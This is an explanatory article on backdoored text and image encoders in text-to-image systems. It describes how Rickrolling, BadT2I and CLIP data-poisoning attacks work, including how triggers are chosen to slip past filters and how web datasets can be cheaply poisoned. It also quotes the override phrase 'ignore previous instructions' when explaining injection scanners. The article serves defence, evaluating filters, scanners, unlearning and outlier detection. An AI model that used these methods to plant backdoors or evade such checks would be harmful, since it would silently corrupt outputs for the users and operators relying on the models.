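# Defending against backdoored encoders in image recognition and text-to-image systems

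## What a backdoored encoder is and how it steers an image generator

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most such systems combine several neural networks, and the people who assemble them usually download some of these ready-made instead of training them all. One of the downloaded networks is usually an encoder, which turns text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs get similar embeddings, and other networks work from the embedding instead of the original words or pixels.

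A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a network by an attacker that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a character, a word or a small patch in a photograph. The output the attacker wants is called the target. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a coloured patch might make the network predict the same class for any picture. A backdoor in an encoder is a bigger problem, because a single encoder can feed a classifier, a search engine and an image generator, and all of them inherit its faults. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) say in *Rickrolling the Artist* that they were the first to attack a text-to-image system through its text encoder.

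### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user gives the prompt "a boat on a lake" to Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator used for experiments in much of this research.

A tokenizer first lower-cases the text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary) and pads the sequence to a set length. Because it works on character codes rather than the shapes on the screen, two prompts that look identical to a reader can produce different tokens. For example, the Latin o is U+006F in Unicode and the Cyrillic о is U+043E. Characters that look alike but have different codes are called homoglyphs.

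The text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding. The network that makes the picture receives only this embedding, not the words, so whoever controls the encoder controls which description the rest of the system works from.

The picture itself comes from a diffusion model. To train one, engineers take an image x_0 and mix it with random noise ε in many small steps. In the standard form that Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out, the image after t steps is

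x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from near 1 to near 0, so that the image fades and the noise takes over. The denoising network learns to estimate ε from x_t, and training minimises the squared error of that estimate. To generate a new picture, the system runs the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. An early design used 1,000 steps. Later ones skip steps and give up some quality for speed. Stable Diffusion does this work on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder converts the end result into pixels.

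The embedding enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers. At each step, these layers compute how much weight to give each token's part of the embedding in each region of the image. A token's weights across the image form its cross-attention map. The map for "boat" should be strongest roughly where the boat takes shape.

### CLIP and why so many systems share it

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which the AI company OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings lie in one shared space. Its training data are images from the web with their captions. For a batch of such pairs, let s_jk be the similarity between the embedding of image j and the embedding of caption k. In the version that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language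 Image Pretraining*, give, image j contributes

−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk / τ) ]

to the loss, where τ is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. The term is small when image j lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching term runs from each caption to the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Nobody has to label anything by hand.

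The shared space makes the encoders useful for tasks they weren't trained on. To classify a photograph, one compares its embedding with the embeddings of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training. The same comparison can be used to search for images. The text encoder alone can give an image generator a representation of what a prompt describes. In 2022 Struppek and colleagues named Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and eDiff-I as generators that used CLIP's text encoder. They wrote that retraining CLIP takes hundreds of GPU hours per model, which is a good reason to download it instead. They also pointed out that most applications use the encoder unchanged. An attacker therefore doesn't need to make the backdoor survive further training.

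### The Rickrolling attack

Struppek and colleagues altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion and left everything else alone. In their leading example the prompt asks for boats on a lake, one o in it is Cyrillic, and the system returns pictures of the singer Rick Astley. (Rickrolling is the internet prank of luring people to one of his music videos.)

The altered encoder is meant to give nearly the same embedding as the clean one when a prompt lacks the trigger, and to give the clean encoder's embedding of the target description when the trigger is present. In the second case, the denoising network works normally but from the wrong description, so inspecting that network would reveal nothing wrong.

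A trigger can replace the whole image, so that the user's description has no effect, or it can change one attribute and keep the rest, for example by turning the same scene black-and-white or adding glasses to the same person. A user would notice an unexpected picture of Rick Astley, but a changed attribute is much easier to miss. Struppek and colleagues used the ordinary word "male" as a trigger to show how a backdoor could slant the way a generator depicts people. Neither kind of backdoor worked every time. Parts of the original prompt sometimes survived a whole-image backdoor, some prompts needed more than one swapped character, and attribute changes sometimes failed on celebrities with a distinctive look.

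Emojis and names also worked as triggers in the experiments, as well as homoglyphs, and the researchers doubted that scanning for non-Latin characters would be enough. The victim doesn't have to type the trigger. A tool that offers to improve the user's prompt could insert it, or the user could copy a prompt containing it from a web page. The encoder itself might reach victims through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository.

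Struppek and colleagues also used the same method for a benign purpose, mapping words associated with nudity to an empty description so that the generator ignored them. A defender who finds a remapped word therefore knows that someone tampered with the encoder, but not necessarily as an attack.

### How little ordinary use reveals

Backdoored encoders are hard to vet because they are trained to match the clean encoder on ordinary prompts. Struppek and colleagues trained five encoders with one whole-image backdoor each and compared them with the clean original. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a standard set of labelled photographs, averaged 69.24%, against 69.82% for the clean encoder. The embeddings of ordinary prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the clean ones, where 1 means the same direction. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically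 from real ones (lower is better), rose from 17.05 to 17.54. Images from triggered prompts matched the target description about as well as images that a clean Stable Diffusion made when prompted directly for the target.

They then put up to 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character. Clean accuracy fell slightly with whole-image targets and stayed level with attribute targets. The triggers still worked, although the whole-image ones moved embeddings less precisely as more were added. The encoder with 32 backdoors also worked, unmodified, in a search engine over LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. When the researchers sent the same query 32 times, changing one character each time, the search engine returned images close to the various targets.

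A buyer who runs a standard benchmark or tries a few hundred prompts would probably notice nothing wrong, with one known exception. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that averages over general prompts hide damage close to the target. They tested a Rickrolling encoder with a black-and-white target on 120 prompts that asked for that style in plain words, such as "grayscale photo", with no trigger, and on 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". When asked for a black-and-white picture of a cat, the backdoored system could return a colour one. The similarity between image and prompt fell by as much as 0.10, about a third, on the style prompts and hardly changed on the neutral ones (p < 0.001 for the difference between the groups).

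The effect depends on the target and the method. When the target was a dog, prompts about puppies and dog breeds showed no significant shift (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still report severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence for this is weak because related and unrelated prompts lost the same amount at the worst 1%. A lighter attack that changes only the embedding of one placeholder token barely affected the style prompts either. An odd failure in one narrow style may therefore be a symptom of a backdoor, but looking for such failures is a poor way to check for one. Chen and Zhu had a clean copy of the encoder for comparison and chose their prompts knowing the target.

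### Other places where a backdoor can sit

A backdoored image encoder gives any photograph containing the trigger patch the target's embedding. Huang and colleagues report that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training pairs can be enough to implant such a backdoor. An attacker can instead backdoor the denoising network, leaving the embedding correct but changing how the network turns it into a picture. *PEPPER* (2025), a paper on defending image generators, puts the attacks VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit in this group. A LoRA adapter, a small file of weights that users download to give a generator a new style or subject, can carry a backdoor while the base model stays frozen. *When LoRA Betrays* describes an attack of this kind. The trigger can also be in the starting noise, where reading the prompt won't reveal it. *BadBlocks* (2025) credits the TrojDiff attack with placing it there first.

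Finding no backdoor in the text encoder therefore doesn't show that the other parts of the image generator are safe. Someone who adds an adapter from an unknown source to a trusted base model has a new model to vet.

### Cases outside the laboratory

There seems to be no public report of a deliberately planted backdoor in an image encoder or image generator that people were using without knowing about it. The closest case was accidental. Huang and colleagues ranked the images in CC3M, a web dataset of roughly three million captioned pictures, by how far their embeddings stood apart from their neighbours. Among the top-ranked images they noticed similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption, which occurred 798 times, or about 0.03% of the dataset. They suspected that the repetition alone had created a trigger. To test this, they searched for a small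 pattern that would act like a backdoor trigger in two models, a CLIP model of their own and one that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on the larger dataset CC12M and released. Both searches recovered what they identified as the birthday cake. Pasted onto test photographs, the pattern from the OpenCLIP model produced the target classification 98.92% of the time. Because an optimised pattern can mislead a clean model too, the likeness to the cake pictures is stronger evidence than the success rate.

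Some deliberately backdoored image models are available on public sites, labeled as backdoored. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, researchers have posted a backdoored denoising network for Stable Diffusion. According to its description, an invisible zero-width space triggers the backdoor, which turns a motorbike into a bike. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, cites PoisonGPT as proof that backdoored models have appeared "in the wild", but PoisonGPT was a language model that its makers uploaded as a demonstration.

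The confirmed attacks on model-sharing sites are of a different kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from behaviour learned in the model's weights, which involves no malicious code. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. These contained hidden malware and doctored chat templates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes related flaws in Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month, that let a crafted model repository run code on the user's machine. A security firm made the flaws public in July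 2026, after version 0.38.0 had fixed them in May.

Scanning downloaded model files and updating the library are sensible precautions, but neither detects or removes a backdoor in the weights. The lack of known cases may therefore mean that nobody plants such backdoors, or that few people have looked for them. In February 2026, Microsoft described a weight scanner that works on language models, but it had not yet explored applying the scanner to multimodal models.

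### The defender's four questions

What a defender can find out depends on what he or she has access to.

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Is the training data poisoned? | The dataset, and usually a model trained on it |
| Is the model backdoored? | Usually the weights (white-box access), often some clean inputs, sometimes a trusted copy for comparison |
| Is this prompt triggered? | The running system, either with its internal signals (white-box) or with prompts and images only (black-box) |
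| Can the model be repaired? | The weights and the freedom to change them, often clean data, sometimes the trigger |

Someone who downloads an encoder can rarely check its training data, because the data do not come with it. A customer who uses a generator through a company's web interface can mostly only judge single prompts, without access to the model itself. Answering one question about a backdoor may also leave others open. Huang and colleagues note that after reconstructing a trigger, or establishing that a model has a backdoor, the owner still has to remove the backdoor separately. Microsoft says that a useful check of a language model must work without the defender knowing the trigger or the target in advance, and the same applies here.

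### How researchers score a defence

Research on all four questions uses the same few measures. As a made-up example, suppose a service places a detector in front of its image generator and receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total | Target images without the detector | Target images with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 | 95 | 9 |
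| Clean prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

- Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 90 of 135, or 67%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 77%. It is low if either of them is low.
- The false alarm rate is the share of clean prompts that the detector flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
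- The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that end in the attacker's target. It is 95% without the detector and 9% with it.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted label is the target, so successes are easy to count. A generated image can partly match a target description, so Struppek and colleagues thought a success rate was a poor fit for generators and measured similarity to the target instead. When a paper does report a success rate for a generator, the figure depends on the person or program that judged the images.

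Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If the detector in the table output only "flag" or "pass", its AUROC would be 92.5%.

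That figure could be badly misleading for a real service, because one prompt in ten is triggered in the table and a real service may see far fewer. If the same detector screened a million prompts of which 100 were triggered, it would still flag 90 of the 100, but it would also flag about 50,000 clean prompts. Precision would drop from 67% to under 0.2%, while recall, the false alarm rate and AUROC would not change.

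## Filtering characters and keywords out of prompts

The simplest defence against a triggered prompt is to check its text before it reaches the encoder. This needs no access to the model's weights, takes almost no computing time and works with any image generator. However, because the check relies only on how the prompt is written, an attacker can try to design a trigger that passes it.

Operators can choose from several text filters of increasing strictness. Four characters illustrate the differences: Cyrillic о (U+043E), the letter å (U+00E5), the invisible zero-width space (U+200B), and the grinning face emoji (U+1F600). Researchers have built working backdoors using each of these types.

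### From a blocklist to an ASCII-only rule

A blocklist filter rejects any prompt that contains a string from a list of those used in known attacks. It stops any of the four characters only after someone has added that character to the list. The filter should compare whole words, because "latte" occurs inside "platter" and "beautiful cat" inside "beautiful cathedral". It should also ignore capitalization, because CLIP's tokenizer converts the prompt to lowercase.

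A defender can scan prompts by script without knowing the trigger. Unicode gives every character a script property, such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic, and the scan rejects letters from any script but Latin. It stops Cyrillic о but passes å, a Latin letter used in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. It also passes the zero-width space and the emoji, because Unicode assigns both to a catch-all script called Common. Common also includes digits, punctuation and the ordinary space, so a scan that rejected it would reject almost every prompt.

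A more lenient scan flags only words that mix scripts. It accepts a prompt in Russian but flags "boat" if one of its letters is Cyrillic. It misses a Cyrillic о standing alone between two English words, because that о counts as a word in a single script.

Normalisation instead deals with characters that Unicode can encode in more than one way. For example, å can be a single code point or a plain a followed by a combining ring (U+030A). Each of the four standard normalisation forms converts these variants to a single encoding. NFC joins the letter and the ring, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same and also replace "compatibility" characters with plain ones, so the Roman numeral Ⅰ (U+2160) becomes an ordinary capital I.

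None of the four Unicode normalisation forms turns Cyrillic о into Latin o. Unicode treats them as different letters, and normalisation only merges different encodings of what Unicode counts as the same character. Normalisation also leaves the zero-width space and the emoji unchanged. NFD and NFKD split å into an a and a combining ring, but a filter needs a separate step to delete the ring.

Unicode Technical Standard 39 deals with look-alikes through a table of "confusable" characters. To compare two strings, a program splits accented letters as in NFD, drops characters that normally display as nothing, replaces each remaining character with its representative from the table, and normalises again. If the results match, the strings are confusable. This process changes Cyrillic о to Latin o and removes the zero-width space, but it leaves the emoji in place and keeps the ring on å, which therefore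 doesn't match a.

The standard intends this result for comparison only. A filter that passed it to an image generator would damage ordinary English, because the table replaces m with rn, so "modern home" would become "rnodern horne". A practical filter would apply only the rows that replace a non-ASCII character with an ASCII one. It would still garble Russian prompts, because several common Cyrillic letters have Latin lookalikes and the others don't, so words would be only partly converted.

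The strictest rule accepts only ASCII, a set of 128 characters made up of unaccented Latin letters, digits, basic punctuation and some control codes. It stops all four characters, but it also rejects "café", the curly apostrophes that word processors insert, and prompts in most languages other than English.

### Eight published triggers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, tested a detector on several published attacks. For BadT2I, which poisons the generator's training data, their trigger was the zero-width space in one version and the sentence "I like this photo." in another. They used "beautiful cat" for EvilEdit and "cool car" for MasqLoRA, which hides its backdoor in a LoRA adapter. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used å as the trigger for Rickrolling and "latte" for VillanDiffusion. The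 table shows the results of running these triggers, Cyrillic о and an emoji through the filters.

| Trigger | Attack | Blocklist | Script scan | Normalisation (NFKC) | Look-alike mapping | ASCII-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic о (U+043E) | Rickrolling | Only if listed | Stops | Passes | Stops | Stops |
| å (U+00E5) | Rickrolling | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stops |
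| Zero-width space (U+200B) | BadT2I | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Stops | Stops |
| An emoji | Rickrolling | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stops |
| "latte" | VillanDiffusion | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "beautiful cat" | EvilEdit | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "cool car" | MasqLoRA | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
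| "I like this photo." | BadT2I | Only if listed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The ASCII-only rule stops every special character in the table but none of the words. Wang and colleagues used a larger set of triggers to test ways to repair a model, with eight single characters for Rickrolling and eight words or short strings, including "coffee", "kitty" and "github", for VillanDiffusion. The ASCII-only rule would stop all eight characters but none of the strings. A script scan would miss the strings too, along with three of the characters, because á, å and õ are Latin letters.

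An attacker who avoids special characters can still get a reliable backdoor by using words as triggers. Before any repair, the eight strings produced the attacker's target in 94% to 100% of triggered prompts, and the eight characters did so in 91% to 98%. The two groups came from different attacks on different parts of the model, so the higher range for strings doesn't show that words are better triggers.

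In the Rickrolling paper, Struppek and colleagues thought a scan for non-Latin characters would probably miss both acronyms and emojis. An acronym in capital letters is ASCII, so even a filter that allows only ASCII characters would pass it.

Character filters are still worth having for the triggers they do stop. A user who copies a prompt from a web page can't see a zero-width space or tell a Cyrillic о from a Latin o, but could at least notice an added word. Removing invisible characters and warning about words that mix scripts has little downside in an English-language service. Removing every invisible character would cause problems elsewhere, because Persian spelling relies on one of them (U+200C) and many combined emojis rely on another (U+200D).

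### Why a list of words can't keep up

An operator could respond by adding words to the blocklist, but the attacker can then choose a trigger that isn't on it. The attacker can read a public list, and anyone who can submit prompts can work out what is on a secret one by seeing which prompts the service refuses. Struppek and colleagues write that a trigger can be chosen from all possible input tokens, including virtually any word or name.

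CLIP's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. If a trigger consists of two tokens in a fixed order, there are 49,408², or about 2.4 billion, possibilities. With three tokens, there are about 120 trillion. Many of these combinations are gibberish that no user would type, but the sensible ones are still too many to list.

Testing every possible trigger on the model isn't practical either. Wang and colleagues measured about 14 seconds to generate one image on an RTX 3080 graphics card. Generating one image for every single token would therefore take about eight days, which is feasible for a determined defender, but one for every pair of tokens would take almost 1,100 years. Comparing embeddings instead of images would be much faster, but it would test only the encoder, and the attacker could use a longer trigger, such as "I like this photo.", which has four words and a full stop.

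Blocking words related to a suspected target, such as food words to prevent hidden advertising for a restaurant, may miss the trigger because the two need not be related. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image generators, mostly using triggers that fitted the target, such as "tasty" for the McDonald's logo and "freedom" for the anarchy symbol. When they varied how closely the trigger's meaning matched the target, they found that unrelated triggers could work too.

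An attacker loses little by using an ordinary word as the trigger instead of an unusual character. Braun and colleagues compared a homoglyph, a Greek omicron (U+03BF) in place of Latin o, with common adjectives and nouns across two models and several targets. On average, the homoglyph produced the target in 57.8% of triggered prompts, and the words did so in 52.5%. They suggest that a model learns an unusual character more easily as a trigger because it rarely occurs in normal text, while a common word already has a meaning and appears in many clean prompts.

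Each blocked word also inconveniences honest users. Few people need to type U+200B, but a service that refuses "latte" can't fulfill requests for pictures of lattes, and one that refuses "cool" rejects many harmless prompts. The popularity of "cool" also helps the attacker, since users will type it without a malicious tool inserting it. Some attacks use a meaning as the trigger, so many different wordings activate it and no list of strings could contain them all.

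### Four ready-made scanners

An operator who doesn't want to write a filter can install one of the commercial or free scanners made to protect language models. Braun and colleagues tested four of them in 2026 with backdoored unified autoregressive models, which generate text and images as a single sequence of tokens. The difference from diffusion models matters little in this test because the scanners examine only the prompt.

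Two of the scanners, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PromptInjection from Protect AI's LLM Guard toolkit, were neural classifiers for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. The other two, InvisibleText and Gibberish, also came from LLM Guard. InvisibleText is a fixed rule that flags Unicode's format, private-use and unassigned characters. Gibberish is a classifier that detects noise and word salad.

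Braun and colleagues gave each scanner 100 clean prompts and 100 triggered versions for each type of trigger. The triggers were a Greek omicron replacing every o in the prompt, and the inserted words "freedom", "proud", "tasty", "cool" and "smart".

| Scanner | Omicron trigger | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Almost none flagged | Almost none flagged |
| LLM Guard PromptInjection | Almost none flagged | Almost none flagged |
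| LLM Guard InvisibleText | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard Gibberish | 70% | 4–6% |

The two injection classifiers failed because they learned to recognise phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a request for a picture of a cool bus shelter contains none. InvisibleText missed the omicron because the omicron is an ordinary visible letter. Its rule would flag the zero-width space in BadT2I, but the test didn't include that trigger.

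The gibberish detector did better with the omicron, although nobody designed it for this purpose. Braun and colleagues think the classifier treated the text as slightly nonsensical because of the swapped letters. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean prompts, but with a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

The 70% may also be too optimistic for a real attack. The trigger in this test changed every o, which disfigures several words in a typical prompt. Most of the Rickrolling examples needed only one swapped character, and a prompt with one odd letter would presumably look less like gibberish. The clean prompts were probably also easy to classify. They came from the set that Braun and colleagues had used to plant the anarchy symbol, built from neutral templates such as "a bus shelter with a poster". Prompts from experienced users often end in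 a string of style keywords and artists' names, which a gibberish detector might well flag.

Braun and colleagues conclude that stopping such backdoors will probably require defending the data or the model, not just filtering prompts. Their results support this for common words, which all four scanners missed almost entirely. For unusual characters, the test mainly shows that the scanners check for other things, since a simple check for letters outside the Latin script would have caught every omicron.

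### Looking for words that don't fit

The gibberish detector worked, to the extent that it did, because the trigger made the text less natural. Perplexity filters build on the same idea. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words w_1 to w_n it is

exp[ −(1/n) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)) ]

where p is the probability that the language model gives each word after reading the ones before it. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and a text with a word that makes no sense in its place has a high one.

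The best-known filter of this kind is ONION, which Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2021 for text classifiers. It removes one word at a time and measures the perplexity again. If p_0 is the perplexity of the full text and p_i the perplexity without word i, then word i has the suspicion score

f_i = p_0 − p_i

A large positive score means the text reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The defender needs a separate language model to compute the scores, but does not need to know the trigger or have access to the protected model.

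Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker uses the meaningless string "cf" as a trigger. "A cf boat on a lake" might have a perplexity of 900 and "a boat on a lake" one of 80. Removing "cf" then lowers the perplexity by 820, far more than removing any other word would, so ONION removes it. If the trigger is "cool" instead, "a cool boat on a lake" might have a perplexity of 95. Removing "cool" lowers it by only 15, about as much as removing a harmless adjective would. A threshold low enough to catch "cool" would also remove most of the descriptive words from clean prompts.

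ONION also has difficulty with triggers that are whole sentences, such as "I like this photo." It removes one word at a time, and the sentence reads worse without "like" or "photo", so its words can get low or even negative suspicion scores. A homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic letter in "boat", probably makes the word very unlikely under the language model. ONION would then delete the whole word, which removes the trigger but also the subject of the picture, so replacing the letter would be better.

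The Rickrolling paper left open whether defences from language processing could be adapted to image generators. Braun and colleagues cite ONION as one useful starting point but didn't test it. Image prompts seem hard for ONION to handle because many are lists of keywords rather than sentences, and a language model will assign low probability to much of a clean prompt too. An operator can also have a language model rewrite the whole prompt instead of deleting single words, and the rewriting may remove a common word by accident.

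### Clean models react to odd characters too

Unusual characters in a prompt can change the picture even in a clean model, so an operator who lets them through and notices this effect has not necessarily found a backdoor. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, without planting a backdoor in either, in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*.

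Replacing an o in the DALL-E 2 prompt "a photo of an actress" with a similar-looking Korean, Arabic or Oriya character gave the women in the pictures the appearance and dress that the model associated with the script. It hardly mattered which word contained the swapped letter. Changing the article in "A city in bright sunshine" to a Greek capital alpha was enough to produce cities with traditional Greek architecture.

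To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion v1.5, the researchers wrote 30 simple prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and clothing. For each prompt and character, they inserted the character between two words, generated 100 images, and compared them with images generated from the same starting noise and the same prompt without the character. They used a separate model, BLIP-2, to answer questions about each image, such as whether the people in it looked Korean.

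| Character added | Subject | "Yes" without it | "Yes" with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο (U+03BF) | Buildings | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| Cyrillic о (U+043E) | Buildings | 0% | 10.5% |
| Arabic heh (U+0647) | People | 4.7% | 45.4% |
| Korean ㅇ (U+3147) | People | 0.8% | 67.7% |
| ọ (U+1ECD), used in several African languages | People | 12.3% | 99.1% |

Some of these effects are as strong as those of a planted backdoor. The effects vary a good deal with the character and the subject. Cyrillic о, the main trigger in the Rickrolling experiments, had the weakest effect of the five.

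The cause is the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a Latin letter from the embedding of a non-Latin letter and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the culture associated with the non-Latin letter, although the prompt contained no unusual characters. CLIP had presumably learned the association from the few non-English captions in its mostly English training data. A multilingual version of CLIP showed no significant association between the characters of a script and words for its culture, and an image generator trained for 18 languages reacted much less to the characters.

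An odd image after an odd character is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A much better test is to run the same prompt with the same starting noise through a trusted copy of the model. If both copies change in the same way, the character's learned associations explain the change. Without a trusted copy, what appears in the image is still a hint. A clean model would add Greek columns in response to a Greek letter, but not Rick Astley in response to a Cyrillic one. A backdoor that changes how people look would be much harder to tell from the natural effect. Struppek and colleagues found that the natural effect tends to fade in long prompts and can be overridden by strong explicit descriptions, such as a celebrity's name. That doesn't reliably separate the two either, since Rickrolling's attribute backdoors also sometimes failed on celebrities.

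The natural effect is also a reason not to filter too strictly. Struppek and colleagues consider placing a script detector in front of the model and mapping look-alike characters to Latin letters, but object that both would prevent people from using words from their own language that have no Latin spelling. They add that users can benefit from the effect, since one character from their own script steers the images away from the Western defaults of these models.

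### Teaching the encoder to ignore homoglyphs

As an alternative to filtering, Struppek and colleagues retrained the encoder so that chosen homoglyphs no longer made a difference. They call this homoglyph unlearning. It starts from two copies of the encoder: a frozen one, E, and one whose weights change, E′. For a set of homoglyphs H, training minimises

−mean_z S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ_(h∈H) mean_z S(E(z), E′(z_h))

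where S is the cosine similarity, z is an ordinary English prompt, and z_h is the same prompt with one Latin letter replaced by the homoglyph h. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts where they were. The second moves the embedding of each altered prompt to that of its all-Latin original. The rest of the image generator stays as it is, because the new embeddings remain close to the old ones.

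The researchers treated the five characters in the table above together. Training took 500 steps and about 25 minutes on one A100 graphics card, and it removed nearly all of the cultural shift, though a little remained for ọ. The Fréchet Inception Distance worsened by 0.17, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.16 percentage points. These losses are modest for five characters, but it is unclear how they would grow with a list of several hundred.

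Struppek and colleagues tried this only on a clean encoder. It would probably also work on a Rickrolling encoder if the trigger were among the listed homoglyphs. That encoder still gives nearly correct embeddings for all-Latin prompts, so training would replace the attacker's target with the proper description. The training should even help against a backdoor in the denoising network, because the embedding would no longer carry any sign of the character. Both predictions need testing on backdoored models.

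Unlike a filter, unlearning doesn't force the operator to refuse or alter the prompt. But it still needs a list, and every listed character must have a harmless counterpart whose embedding the encoder can copy. Cyrillic о can copy Latin o, but the word "latte" has no such counterpart. Its embedding should represent a latte, and a defender with only the suspect encoder can't tell what that embedding should be.

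## Finding poisoned samples in an encoder's training data

Text filters act when a triggered prompt arrives. An organisation that trains or fine-tunes its own encoder can act earlier by deleting poisoned samples, which are training examples that an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor. To do this, it needs the dataset and usually also a backdoored model trained on it.

### How a few hundred pairs can backdoor CLIP

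During training, CLIP moves the embedding of each image towards the embedding of its caption. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of unrelated scenes that all carry the same small patch and have captions about bananas. The patch is the only feature these images share, so the image encoder learns to associate it with bananas. It will then give most photographs with the patch an embedding close to that of "a photo of a banana". The attacker can do this without touching the training code, by getting the pairs into a collection that someone downloads from the web.

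Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, say they were the first to study such attacks on models like CLIP. They poisoned 300 of the three million pairs in the CC3M dataset, or 0.01%, and the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Comparable attacks on classifiers trained with labels had needed about 1% of the data. Huang and colleagues later used the same poisoning rate with "banana" as the target and reported a 100% success rate.

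Targeted poisoning is a narrower attack that has no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular image. Poisoning three of three million training pairs was enough for a 40% chance of success.

A bigger dataset gives little protection by itself. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs had about the same effect in a dataset of three million as in one of 50,000. Bigger models learned the backdoor more reliably than small ones. The poisoned pairs can all have different captions, so a search for repeated captions may find nothing. Varied captions also help the attacker, because if all the captions were the same, the model could satisfy its training objective by moving that one caption's embedding without changing the image encoder.

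Poisoning a web dataset can be cheap. Curators typically publish a list of links instead of the images, so anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which images its links return. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 for poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset and $10,000 for 0.1%.

### Why poisoned images stand out

A backdoor works only if the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture, which leaves a pattern in the embeddings that a defender can look for. In a backdoored model, Carlini and Terzis found that the embeddings of two random photographs typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while those of two photographs with the trigger patch had a similarity of 0.78. A street scene and a mountain view that both contain the patch therefore lie close together, far from other streets and mountains. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes more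 generally that these attacks change the geometry of the embeddings as well as the final classification, and calls for defences that take this into account.

Clean data contain many tight groups, such as pictures of the same product, so finding tight groups is not enough to identify poisoned images. Huang and colleagues instead compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. If 0.01% of the data are poisoned, the batch compared with a poisoned image will usually contain no other poisoned images, so even its nearest neighbours will be far away.

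### A worked example of the outlier score

One of the scores they use is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), a general-purpose measure from 2014. Let k-dist(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, and let NN_k(q) be the k nearest neighbours of the image q. Then

SLOF_k(q) = (1/k) Σ_(o∈NN_k(q)) k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

The score is around 1 if the points around q are about as densely packed as those around its neighbours, and much higher if the points around q are much sparser.

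As a made-up example, take embeddings that consist of a single number, so that they lie on a line, and let k be 2.

| Sample | Position | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 0 | 2 | (2/1 + 2/1) / 2 = 2 |
| Clean B | 1 | 1 | (1/2 + 1/1) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Clean C | 2 | 1 | (1/1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Clean D | 3 | 2 | (2/1 + 2/1) / 2 = 2 |
| Poisoned | 8 | 6 | (6/2 + 6/1) / 2 = 4.5 |

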